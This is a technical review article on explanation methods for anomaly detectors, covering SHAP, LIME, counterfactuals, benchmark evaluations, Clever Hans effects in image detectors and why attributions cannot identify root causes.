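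These curves can be too narrow because the method holds the other corrections fixed. In the model $x_1+2x_2$, raising $x_1$ by 2 and lowering $x_2$ by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, so many corrections fit equally well. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and a prior variance of 10 for each correction, the true uncertainty about each input's correction is about three times what the curve shows.

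Idé and Abe also applied this version to data on diabetes patients. The most anomalous patient had a high body-mass index but little disease progression. The correction for body-mass index was negative, so they write that the patient would have looked normal if "a little skinnier". They describe such results as actionable advice on how to change things for the better, but this patient was already doing better than the model predicted. Losing weight would bring the prediction closer to the good outcome, but that is no reason to expect any further benefit. In the housing data, the corresponding correction for three expensive districts was a location further south.

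Idé and Abe are more careful elsewhere in the same paper. They accept that the attributions may not show whether a house with many rooms for its price is a bargain or the model has missed something about how rooms affect prices.

Two more methods use the observed outcome. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces one sensor's recent history with its training median and recalculates the anomaly score. A large fall in the score suggests that the sensor is a root cause, but the paper warns that such changes to a model's inputs are not guaranteed to correspond to physical interventions. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the negative log-likelihood and attributes the anomaly to noise terms instead of observed inputs. At $(1.5,-1.5)$, this approach could attribute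 the anomaly to the noise of $-3$ in $Y$. Likelihood compensation can only suggest a different $X$, because the noise is not an input to the model.

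## How well do the explanations perform when tested?

Testing an explanation requires a right answer to compare it with. Real anomalies usually don't come with one, so researchers create it. They can change some features of a normal row and check whether the explanation ranks those features highest, as Takeishi and Kawahara did. They can build a system whose logic they know completely, as Antwarg and colleagues did with hand-set autoencoders. Or they can ask experts to mark the suspicious features in real or staged cases.

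Injected changes are easy to make, but they don't behave like real faults. Suppose a tester takes the average row $(0,0)$ in the running example and sets $X$ to 4. $Y$ stays at 0, so a method that looks at features one at a time easily finds $X$. If $X$ rose to 4 in the real system, $Y$ would rise to about 4 as well, which is 2.8 standard deviations above its mean, and both features would have high z-scores. Tests that alter features independently tend to favour one-at-a-time methods, because the rest of the row doesn't change. This advantage shrinks if the changes are small, because a shift of one or two standard deviations usually stays within a feature's normal range, and only a method that uses correlations will detect it.

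A system with known logic avoids this problem, but it may be much simpler than a real one, and someone still has to define what counts as a correct explanation. Expert labels record what an expert finds suspicious. If the detector relied on something else, an accurate explanation of its score counts as wrong.

### Circuits with one faulty gate

In a later paper, *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, published in the journal *AI*, Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues (2024) object that altering features one by one ignores the relations between them. They instead built a benchmark from digital circuits, whose logic is known. A circuit consists of gates, which take ones and zeros as inputs and output a one or a zero. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and a NAND gate outputs the opposite. The researchers took four standard circuits with 5 to 14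 inputs and made four faulty versions of each by reversing one gate. A combination of inputs is an anomaly if the faulty circuit's output differs from that of the sound circuit.

An algorithm finds the right answer by working backwards from the wrong output. At each gate, it looks for the smallest sets of inputs that would change the gate's output if flipped, and it continues until it reaches the circuit's inputs. In the paper's example, four inputs are 0 and the faulty circuit outputs 1 instead of 0. The algorithm returns only the fifth input, because setting that input to 1 changes the output to 0.

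However, a working circuit would output 1 for the new combination, so the row would still be an anomaly. The answer key lists the inputs that the output depends on, not the changes that would make the row normal. The cause is the reversed gate, which isn't one of the features. Antwarg Friedman and colleagues say they want to find the contributing inputs, not diagnose the faulty part.

The test compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and Sampling SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by random sampling instead of regression. The table shows R-precision. For example, if the key lists three inputs, R-precision is the share of the explanation's top three inputs that are also in the key.

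| Circuit | Inputs | Kernel SHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 74182 | 9 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 74283 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 74181 | 14 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The SHAP methods usually ranked a correct input first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.82 to 0.92. But on the three larger circuits, about a third of the inputs they would have reported were wrong. The detector looked up the circuit's logic instead of learning it, so these errors come from the explanations.

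LIME's mean reciprocal rank on the largest circuit was 0.20, roughly what a random order would give even if only one input were correct. This may partly reflect how the researchers used it. They describe LIME as drawing its copies from a normal distribution, which produces values other than 0 and 1, although a circuit's inputs can only be 0 or 1. When they added up to six irrelevant inputs, the SHAP methods still performed well, while LIME became much less accurate on both nine-input circuits.

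All these results are somewhat optimistic because Antwarg Friedman and colleagues chose each circuit's background set size based on how well the explanations scored, which a user without an answer key can't do.

### Staged frauds marked by auditors

In *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) used data from a business game in which players ran a simulated company on real accounting software and committed several kinds of fraud. They used labels from auditing experts, who marked the features that pointed to each fraud. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 32,337 normal records and explained its scores for 86 fraudulent ones. They also explained a neural detector's scores for 57 photographs of damaged wire mesh, in which the damaged pixels were known.

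The table shows the average AUC, here the probability that a marked feature ranks above an unmarked one.

| Method | Replacement for missing features | Fraud | Wire mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Training mean | 0.744 | 0.645 |
| SHAP | Zeros | 0.821 | 0.678 |
| SHAP | Nearest normal data | 0.560 | 0.668 |
| SHAP | Search for a low score | 0.886 | 0.577 |
| LIME | Training mean | 0.757 | 0.566 |
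| Integrated gradients | Training mean as baseline | 0.788 | 0.641 |
| Slope times value | None | 0.881 | 0.765 |
| Random numbers | None | 0.227 | 0.502 |

On the fraud data, SHAP and LIME performed almost equally when both used the training mean as the replacement value. Changing only SHAP's replacement values raised its result from 0.56 to 0.89, so they mattered far more than the choice of method. The best replacement values came from Takeishi and Kawahara's search for values with a low anomaly score.

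Replacing missing features with nearby normal data did worst, although it had worked well in Takeishi and Kawahara's tests. This may be because a nearby normal record can have the same suspicious value as the fraudulent one. If that normal record is the only reference, SHAP gives the feature an attribution of zero. Choosing background rows close to the flagged record is therefore less safe than the earlier tests suggested, at least for accounting records.

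Multiplying each feature's value by the slope of the score did about as well as the best version of SHAP and requires only one gradient calculation. Zhang and colleagues' method for LIME is based on the same product. An analyst with access to the network's gradients should probably try this multiplication before methods that need more computation.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret. A random ranking should score about 0.5 but scored 0.227 on the fraud data, perhaps because of how the researchers encoded or combined the features. Comparing methods is therefore safer than judging how good any one method is.

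No version of SHAP or LIME did well on the wire mesh. Replacing pixels with their average leaves a blurred patch that looks nothing like normal mesh, so the detector still finds an anomaly after the damage is gone. The search for a low score found images that looked identical to the damaged original but that the detector scored as normal, so SHAP's calculation relied on the detector's mistakes.

Tritscher and colleagues chose accurate detectors so that a bad detector wouldn't make a good explanation look wrong. For the fraud data, they even rejected the most accurate one because its decisions were erratic. These choices make the comparison cleaner, but explanations of an ordinary detector may match the experts less well.

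The same research group found a similar dependence in network security. The University of Würzburg's *Evaluating feature relevance XAI in network intrusion detection* (2023) concludes that SHAP can produce high-quality explanations of intrusion detectors, but that default settings and common choices of replacement data do not carry over from one detector to another. Good results on one detector are therefore weak evidence that SHAP will explain another well.

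### When does the Shapley value find a faulty sensor?

Fang and Blum calculate when the Shapley value should help, whereas benchmarks measure how often a method succeeds on particular data. They compare deciding whether a given sensor is faulty from its own score with deciding from its Shapley value. Both methods use ideal classifiers, built from the exact distributions of normal and faulty readings.

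The Shapley value has no advantage if the sensors are independent. Adding a sensor to any group then raises the group's score by the sensor's own score, so averaging over all groups gives that same score.

Correlated sensors are different because a sound sensor shows roughly what its neighbour should read. Fang and Blum analyse two sensors, of which only the first can be faulty. Its Shapley value is then

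$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(1)+v(1,2)\bigr],$$

the average of its own score and the score of both readings together.

In the running example, suppose that a fault adds 3 to the reading of $X$ half the time and that $Y$ is always sound. With the best threshold for each test, judging $X$ by its own reading gives the wrong answer 6.7% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the Shapley value and 1.7% for the joint score $v(1,2)$ alone. The Shapley value improves on the reading only because it includes the joint score, and it does worse than the joint score alone because it combines it with a less informative one.

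Fang and Blum's other result mentioned earlier, that the Shapley test does worse when the correlation is strongly negative, is wrong. Reversing the sign of the second sensor's readings turns a negative correlation into a positive one without adding or removing information, so the error rate can't change. Their proof treats a coefficient as positive, but it is negative in this case.

Their simulated error rates can't be right either. For a correlation of 0.8 and a fault of 1.5 standard deviations, they report a 3% error rate for the Shapley test, but even the best possible test would be wrong 10.6% of the time. By their own formula, the Shapley test beats the single-sensor test for any non-zero correlation in this setting.

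The benefit depends on knowing that the second sensor is working properly, and someone looking for a fault usually doesn't know which sensors to trust. In the earlier simulation by Blum and colleagues, the second sensor was faulty, and the Shapley test wrongly flagged the first.

### Disturbing a real computer system

For *Exathlon*, Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020) created anomalies by disturbing a real system instead of altering its data afterwards. They ran ten data-processing programs on a cluster of four computers over two and a half months and recorded 2,283 measurements every second. In some runs they deliberately caused problems, for example by flooding a program with input, cutting off its input or occupying the processors. This produced 97 anomalies of six kinds, whose effects spread through the measurements as they would in practice.

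The labels mark when each disturbance and its effects began and ended, but not which measurements an explanation should include. Jacob and colleagues therefore measured how long the explanations were and how much they varied. They applied LIME to an autoencoder with 19 features. The other two methods, EXstream and MacroBase, compare the anomalous period with the normal data just before it and don't use the detector's score.

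In the table, variation is the effective number of different features across a set of explanations, divided by the average length of an explanation. A value of 1 means that a method always named the same features.

| Method | Features per explanation | Variation, same anomaly resampled | Variation, anomalies of the same kind | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXstream | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 0.01 seconds |
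| MacroBase | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2 seconds |
| LIME | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 245 seconds |

LIME was the least stable of the three methods when the researchers drew different samples from one anomaly. In one case, where a program's input had stopped, they generated five explanations with each method. No feature appeared in more than three of LIME's explanations, while all of EXstream's contained the same single feature. Some of LIME's variation may come from the autoencoder, since LIME was the only method that explained a model.

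LIME's explanations varied slightly less than the others' across separate anomalies of the same kind, but this is little reason to prefer it, because they varied about as much within a single anomaly. EXstream's explanations were consistent within each anomaly but often included different features for the next one of the same kind. LIME also took four minutes per explanation, which was too slow to help an operator prevent a crash, although newer hardware and other settings would change that figure.

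Different explanations of the same anomaly can all be reasonable. When a program's input stops, the numbers of records received and processed fall, as does processor use. EXstream picks one of these related measurements, while MacroBase lists them all. The benchmark has no labels for features, so it can't show which explanation is more correct.

### How much do the methods disagree?

Even when the correct explanation is unknown, a user can check whether two methods agree. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 pairs of explanation set-ups on each of four network datasets, using supervised classifiers trained on labelled attacks. The average rank correlation between two set-ups was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two top-five lists typically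 had only one or two features in common.

Some of these pairs explained different models, which could legitimately rely on different features. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed when they explained the same neural network. On one dataset their rank correlation was −0.14, so a feature that one method ranked high was slightly more likely to rank low than high in the other.

Correlated features are a likely reason for the disagreement. *I choose you*, a study of intrusion detectors, suggests that training on correlated features may cause it, and *Irreconcilable differences?* reports that removing the correlations can significantly improve agreement, depending on the data and the model. In the running example, replacing $Y$ with the difference $Y-X$ makes the detector's two features uncorrelated, and the alarm at $(3,4)$ becomes $(3,1)$. Before the change, the fixed baseline, the minimum, and the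 marginal and conditional versions all gave different answers. After it, the first two both give contributions of 9 and 1, and the last two both give 8 and 0. However, the explanation now refers to a difference between two readings, and with hundreds of features the new combinations may have no clear meaning.

Redundant features cause a related problem. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The second column adds no information, but many explanation methods split the credit between the two columns, so temperature can rank lower. The paper's tests, which were not specific to anomaly detection, also showed that explanations can change after small amounts of noise or minor model updates.

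The impossible inputs described earlier also cause disagreement. For example, LIME can create a network connection that doesn't use TCP but has settings that exist only in TCP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed how LIME draws its copies and repaired any that broke such rules. In six of 12 cases, standard LIME had named exactly the same top features in repeated runs. With the new copies, the average overlap in those cases fell to 0.575, so the original consistency depended on how LIME drew its copies.

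The change also affected a common test of faithfulness, which checks whether replacing highly ranked features with their means changes the model's output more than replacing others. The result switched between positive and negative in five of 12 cases. But LIME became better at finding features that an artificial attack had altered, ranking one first in 15% of cases, up from 6%. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repairs together, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

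Explanations can also agree without being correct. In the same study, the adapted versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another method for neural networks, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with each other on one dataset. They explained the same network and chose their reference rows by the same rule, so they shared most of their assumptions. Outside anomaly detection, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared attributions for features inside a language model. The attributions had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but of at most 0.28 with the measured size of the effect of changing those features.

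### Do analysts decide better with explanations?

An explanation can match an answer key and still be useless to the reader. The trials with warranty experts and bank auditors described earlier had no comparison group.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled comparison with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a supervised classifier already in use. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the classifier's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

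The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, perhaps because they were tempted to stop looking. Adding the explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Because the stages followed one another, practice may account for some of the gain in speed. It can't easily explain the loss of accuracy, since practice should have made the analysts more accurate. They liked LIME least, probably because its explanations hardly varied from case to case.

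In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the experiment closer to everyday fraud review and found no evidence that the explanations still had a benefit over the score alone. They argue that seemingly minor design choices can reverse such an experiment's conclusion.

Neither experiment used an unsupervised anomaly detector, so the results may not carry over to one. A fraud classifier has learned from past frauds, so its explanations often list warning signs that an experienced analyst would check anyway. An anomaly score may come from hundreds of measurements that nobody has time to read, so an explanation could save more time, but a wrong one would also be harder to notice. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether explanations help security analysts. A convincing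 trial would compare analysts given real explanations with some given only the score and others given a plausible but random list of features, because a list can speed people up just by telling them where to stop.

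## What does an explanation show when the detector relies on the wrong features?

An explanation that points to an irrelevant feature may misdescribe the detector. But the detector may actually rely on that feature, in which case the explanation is accurate and the flaw is in the detector.

Suppose the operator in the running example cares only about dangerously high values of $Y$, but the detector's score is $x^2$. The detector still catches some of the dangerous cases, because a high $Y$ usually comes with a high $X$. But if $Y$ jumps to 5 while $X$ stays at 0, the score is 0 and no alarm sounds. As shown earlier, marginal Shapley values attribute the score entirely to $X$, which reveals that the detector ignores $Y$. Conditional values also give $Y$ some credit, which looks more sensible but hides the flaw.

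An explanation can therefore agree with the truth about an anomaly without describing the detector. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) presents a detector that explains whether an image contains a logical anomaly, such as the wrong number of parts, or a structural one, such as surface damage. The explanation names the right type for 73.8% of anomalies, and the paper takes this agreement with the truth as a sign that the explanation reflects the evidence behind the detector's decisions. The paper also gives a better argument, which is that the explanation reuses the scores the detector computes.

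Researchers call a correct answer based on irrelevant features a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's unintended gestures. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines the effect in classifiers. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a popular dataset had a watermark in the lower left corner. A classifier had learned to recognise the watermark and failed when the researchers removed it.

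### Comparing heatmaps with marked defects

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same effect in three detectors: a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector. The deep one-class detector uses a pretrained network to convert an image into features, then measures their distance from a central point. The researchers used handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption (MNIST-C) and photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials (MVTec). They knew the location of every defect.

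To explain a score, they divided it backwards through the detector, layer by layer, until each pixel had a share. In a typical network layer, a unit $k$ with share $R_k$ passes

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\sum_i a_iw_{ik}}\,R_k$$

to its input $j$, where $a_j$ is the input's value and $w_{jk}$ its weight. The other two detectors need no such network calculation. A pixel's share is its squared difference from the autoencoder's copy or, for the density estimator, from the training images, with the nearest ones counting most.

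They then computed a Clever Hans score for each kind of defect by subtracting explanation accuracy from detection accuracy. Detection accuracy is the AUC as a percentage. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect, also as a percentage. It is 100 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap.

| Detector | Images | Detection | Clever Hans score | What the heatmap emphasised |
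|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | The grain, more than the small holes |
| Autoencoder | Bottles | 95.0 | 69.1 | Fine detail near the edge, instead of dirt in the centre |
| Deep one-class | Zippers | 92.4 | 74.9 | The border of the fabric, instead of the open zip |
| Autoencoder | Digits reduced to outlines | 100.0 | 41.4 | The outline, but not the interior that had turned black |
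| Deep one-class | Digits with an added stripe | 100.0 | 59.7 | The stripe's edges |

The autoencoder separated defective bottles from good ones almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its heatmaps and the marked defects was only about 26. The detection results alone would have given no reason to distrust the autoencoder.

A high Clever Hans score is not always this informative. The density estimator scored 53.7 on zippers, but its AUC there was only 61.4, so it separated defective zippers from normal ones poorly. Cosine similarity also penalises incomplete heatmaps. If a heatmap evenly covered a quarter of a defect and nothing else, its similarity would be 50, and a perfect detector would get a Clever Hans score of 50 even though it used no irrelevant pixels.

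### Why does each detector do this?

The density estimator's score is, up to a constant, a soft minimum of the distances to the training images $u_j$:

$$e(x)=-\frac1\gamma\log\sum_j \exp\bigl(-\gamma\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2\bigr).$$

When images have thousands of pixels, a new image tends to be about equally far from every training image. The soft minimum then behaves like an average, and the score is approximately $\lVert x-\bar u\rVert^2$ plus a constant, where $\bar u$ is the average training image. Each plank's grain differs from the average over a large area, so it contributes more to the score than a few small holes do.

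When an autoencoder copies an unusual image badly, the copy may look nothing like a normal image, so the differences between the image and its copy don't necessarily show what is abnormal. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the dirt in the bottle was easier for the network to copy than some normal patterns near the edge.

In the deep one-class detector, the pretrained network discards some of the information in the image. This helps with recognising objects, since a letter is the same letter in bright or dim light, but the discarded information may include the anomaly.

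Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors rely on the wrong features mainly because of how the detectors are structured, whereas classifiers usually do so because of spurious correlations in the training data. Some of their detection results support this without heatmaps. The density estimator's AUC was 8.0 for digits blurred as if seen through frosted glass, so it usually scored the blurred digits as more normal than the clean ones. Blurring probably brings a digit closer to the average image. The deep detector had an AUC of 13.7 for changes in brightness, which the other two detected perfectly. More training images of the same kind would probably not fix either problem.

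The training task can have a similar effect. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) compares two detectors with similar AUCs, 86.1 and 89.6, on pictures of cats and dogs. The heatmaps of the less accurate one sometimes highlighted a human face in the background. Its network had been trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated, and a face is a good clue to which way is up.

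Training data can still cause a detector to rely on the wrong features. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained FCDD, the detector with built-in heatmaps, to treat horses as anomalies. The heatmaps highlighted the watermarks, as well as bars and fences, because many of the horses were jumping or standing in enclosures. However, this detector had seen labelled anomalies during training. A detector trained only on normal images can't learn what tends to accompany an anomaly, which may be why its structure matters more.

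### Is the detector at fault, or the explanation?

The heatmaps for the autoencoder treat its copy of the input as fixed. Like TCCM's residuals, they therefore show where the errors are, but not necessarily which inputs caused them.

The small linear autoencoder in the running example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a fault changes the average row $(0,0)$ to $(0,5)$. The autoencoder reconstructs this as about $(2.2,\,3.6)$, and the squared error of 6.9 is well above the 1% threshold of 2.5. $X$ accounts for 72% of the error, so by this method the detector appears to rely mainly on $X$. But $X$ never changed, so the whole increase in the score came from $Y$. Shapley values with the mean as the baseline attribute the whole increase to $Y$, so the two methods disagree about whether the detector is a Clever Hans.

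The dirt in the bottle could also have spoiled the copy near the edge. Painting over the dirt in the photograph and running the detector again would test this. If the score fell to normal, the detector was responding to the dirt after all.

This objection doesn't apply to the density estimator, which compares each image with fixed training images. However, its heatmaps divide up the whole score, including the part that normal images also have. Suppose the grain adds 100 to the score of every plank and the holes add 20. For a plank with holes, the heatmap attributes 83% of the score to the grain, although only the holes distinguish it from a good plank. Calling this a right answer for the wrong reason seems too strong, but it is still a weakness, because a change of 20 in the grain's contribution could hide the holes or cause a false alarm.

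### What happened when the images changed

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested this kind of weakness directly in a follow-up study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (preprint 2024; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They examined a detector that scores an image by its squared distance to the nearest training images, and chose five MVTec categories in which it worked well.

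The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from the background. To find out why, the researchers rewrote each difference between two images as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from broad shading to fine texture. These patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so the squared distance splits exactly:

$$\lVert x-u\rVert^2=\sum_k\bigl(v_k^\top(x-u)\bigr)^2.$$

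The background's contribution came mostly from its finest patterns, known as high frequencies. Each pixel differed only slightly, but the differences added up across many pixels.

This suggested that the detector would fail if the fine texture disappeared. The researchers had shrunk the original photographs with a fast method that leaves jagged detail. They tested this by switching to a better method that smooths neighbouring pixels. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The images had improved, but losing the fine texture lowered all the anomaly scores, so more defects stayed below the threshold. Resetting the threshold with newly resized normal images might have recovered some of the loss, but an operator would first have to notice the change.

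The remedy was to blur every image slightly before it reached the detector. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five categories. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, compares small patches of an image using features from a pretrained network.

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Distance, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
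| Distance, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Distance, squared differences, with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore, with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The first three rows differ because higher powers give more weight to a few large differences. Suppose a defect changes 10 pixels by 1, while fine texture changes 10,000 pixels by 0.05. With absolute differences, the defect contributes 10 and the texture 500. With squares, the contributions are 10 and 25, and with fourth powers, 10 and about 0.06.

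Blurring would work badly for defects that consist of fine detail, such as hairline cracks. The earlier study tried a different approach, averaging the three detectors' standardised scores. The deep detector alone still had a higher AUC than the combination, but it also had a worse Clever Hans score. The combined heatmaps overlapped more with the defects, partly because they covered more kinds of features. The study did not test whether the combination would cope better with new conditions.

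Here the explanation worked well for debugging. It suggested a specific weakness, a test that didn't depend on the explanation confirmed it, and the researchers could then fix it. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, stresses that the usual benchmarks cannot detect such flaws. The training and test images in these benchmarks come from the same source, so an irrelevant feature is as useful in the test as in training.

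Detectors that use embeddings can inherit a flaw from the network that produced the embeddings. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a network trained on medical images and found that it represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because the images had similar text printed on them. A classifier built on its embeddings was 88.6% accurate, but in the more varied of the two X-ray collections, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without the disease. A nearest-neighbour detector using the same embeddings might flag X-rays because of unusual printed text rather than anything unusual in the lungs.

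### Checking a detector with LIME and SHAP

Rashid and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to check whether their autoencoder flagged hazelnuts and screws for the right reasons. The autoencoder classified 90% of the hazelnuts and 80% of the screws correctly, using thresholds they had chosen on the same images. They then compared each explanation with the known outline of the defect, using whichever heatmap cut-off gave the best overlap.

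Even with this generous cut-off, the overlap was sometimes very poor. The paper shows four screws that the detector correctly flagged, although the highest attributions were on undamaged areas. For one of them, both methods gave low values to the damaged thread. Conversely, the detector missed a hazelnut with a small crack, but the explanations located the crack.

The researchers suggest that some of the screws were flagged for the wrong reason and that only explanation methods could have revealed this. The first claim is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the methods explained a different quantity from the score that triggers the alarm, as noted earlier for LIME. The second claim seems wrong because one could find the pixel with the largest error, which sets that score, and check whether it lies inside the defect. However, damage elsewhere in the image could still have caused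 the error at that pixel.

### What does the reader need to know?

All these checks used the known location of the defect. Without it, readers have to judge for themselves whether the highlighted features are relevant, because the explanation doesn't include that. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that relevance depends on the task. Water in the background is irrelevant if a model should recognise waterbirds by their bodies, but relevant if it should classify birds by habitat. The survey also mentions a model that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from production speed instead of the forces applied. Someone who didn't know the process might have found speed a reasonable explanation.

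A flaw that nobody suspects is even harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands. Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also tended to highlight it for models that didn't use it. They were unreliable when the signal was a blurred background.

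The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who didn't know about the planted signal gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been told about possible signals, those who saw heatmaps still gave a median of 3, and only those using a concept-based method rejected the model, with a median of 2. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, so the user has to suspect the right one.

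These experiments used classifiers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals. Software can also make the search easier. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes programs that group similar heatmaps from a whole dataset, so a person can look for suspicious groups instead of checking thousands of pictures one at a time. The watermarked horses are one of its examples, but a person still has to recognise that the watermark is irrelevant to whether the picture shows a horse.

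Explanations can therefore expose a Clever Hans detector only to a reader who already knows which features matter, though the reader needn't have predicted the particular mistake. When TCCM ranked arched eyebrows among the main signs of an anomaly in photographs of bald people, anyone could see that something was odd. If the features were hundreds of unfamiliar server measurements, a reader could easily mistake an irrelevant one at the top of the list for a discovery.

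## Why can none of these explanations identify a cause?

An explanation of an alarm depends only on the detector, the data and the point that raised the alarm. If two systems share all three, they get the same explanation, even if the alarm has a different root cause in each. Such a pair is easy to build from the running example.

### Two systems with the same detector

In the running example, $X$ causes $Y$. Now imagine a second system in which $Y$ causes $X$. Here $Y$ has mean 0 and variance 2, and

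$$X=\tfrac12Y+M,$$

where the noise $M$ has variance ½ and is independent of $Y$. The variance of $X$ is then $\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac12=1$, and its covariance with $Y$ is $\tfrac12\cdot2=1$, exactly as in the first system. If all the noise is Gaussian, these numbers determine the whole distribution, so nobody could tell the two systems apart from normal data, however much they collected.

Both systems can produce the alarm at $(3,4)$. In the first, $X$ took the value 3 and the noise added 1 to $Y$. In the second, $Y$ took the value 4, which would normally put $X$ at 2, and the noise added 1 to $X$. The table shows how unusual each variable's noise was, measured by squaring the noise and dividing by its variance. A variable with no cause in the system counts as pure noise.

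| System | Noise of $X$ | Noise of $Y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ causes $Y$ | $3^2/1=9$ | $1^2/1=1$ | 10 |
| $Y$ causes $X$ | $1^2/\tfrac12=2$ | $4^2/2=8$ | 10 |

A technician should start with $X$ in the first system and with $Y$ in the second. But the detector is the same in both, and so are LIME's slopes of 4 and 2, the exact contributions of 6 and 4, and the marginal SHAP values of 5 and 3. All three sets of values rank $X$ first, so anyone who treats the top-ranked feature as the root cause will be wrong about the second system.

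The argument also holds without Gaussian noise. Any joint distribution of two variables can be written in two ways, $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and each describes a system that could have produced the data. Extra assumptions can rule one out. For example, if the equations are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the data can reveal the causal direction. But LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches don't use such evidence, and the squared Mahalanobis distance discards it.

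Janzing and colleagues complain in the 2022 version of their paper on root causes that existing explanations of outliers "only describe observed correlations". A more accurate explanation of the same kind could not fix this, because even a perfect description of the detector and the data would be the same for the two systems.

### The Shapley value averages the two accounts

With Takeishi and Kawahara's minimum value function, the Shapley values at $(3,4)$ are $(9+2)/2 = 5.5$ for $X$ and $(1+8)/2 = 4.5$ for $Y$, which are the averages of the two rows in the table.

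The minimum score is 9 when only $X$ is known, 8 when only $Y$ is known and 10 when both are. Adding $X$ first therefore credits $X$ with 9 and $Y$ with 1, which is correct if $X$ causes $Y$. Adding $Y$ first credits $Y$ with 8 and $X$ with 2, which is correct if $Y$ causes $X$. Shapley's formula doesn't use information about which order is causal, so it weights both equally and credits $X$ with 5.5, the average of 9 and 2. This is wrong in both systems, because the noise of $X$ accounts for 9 points in the first and 2 in the second.

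The same thing happens with more features. For Gaussian data, the credits in any given order are the squared entries of

$$\xi=L^{-1}(x-\mu),\qquad \Sigma=LL^\top,$$

where $L$ is a matrix with zeros above the diagonal, called the Cholesky factor, and the features appear in the chosen order. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Root cause discovery via permutations and Cholesky decomposition*, point out that if every cause comes before its effects, the entries of $\xi$ are the standardised noises themselves. Other orders generally mix the noises of several variables. Five features have 120 possible orders, and if they form a causal chain, only one of these puts every cause before its effects. The Shapley value averages that one with the other 119.

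### What happens when someone acts on a counterfactual?

Lowering $X$ to 2.78 or $Y$ to 3.46 clears the alarm at $(3,4)$ if the other feature stays fixed, but in the real system the other feature may change too.

| Action | Score of the counterfactual | Real score if $X$ causes $Y$ | Real score if $Y$ causes $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower $X$ to 2.78 | 9.21 | 8.72 | 9.21 |
| Lower $Y$ to 3.46 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 7.98 |

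If $X$ causes $Y$, lowering $X$ also lowers $Y$ to 3.78, and the score is $2.78^2+1=8.72$. If $Y$ causes $X$, lowering $X$ doesn't change $Y$, and the counterfactual's score is correct.

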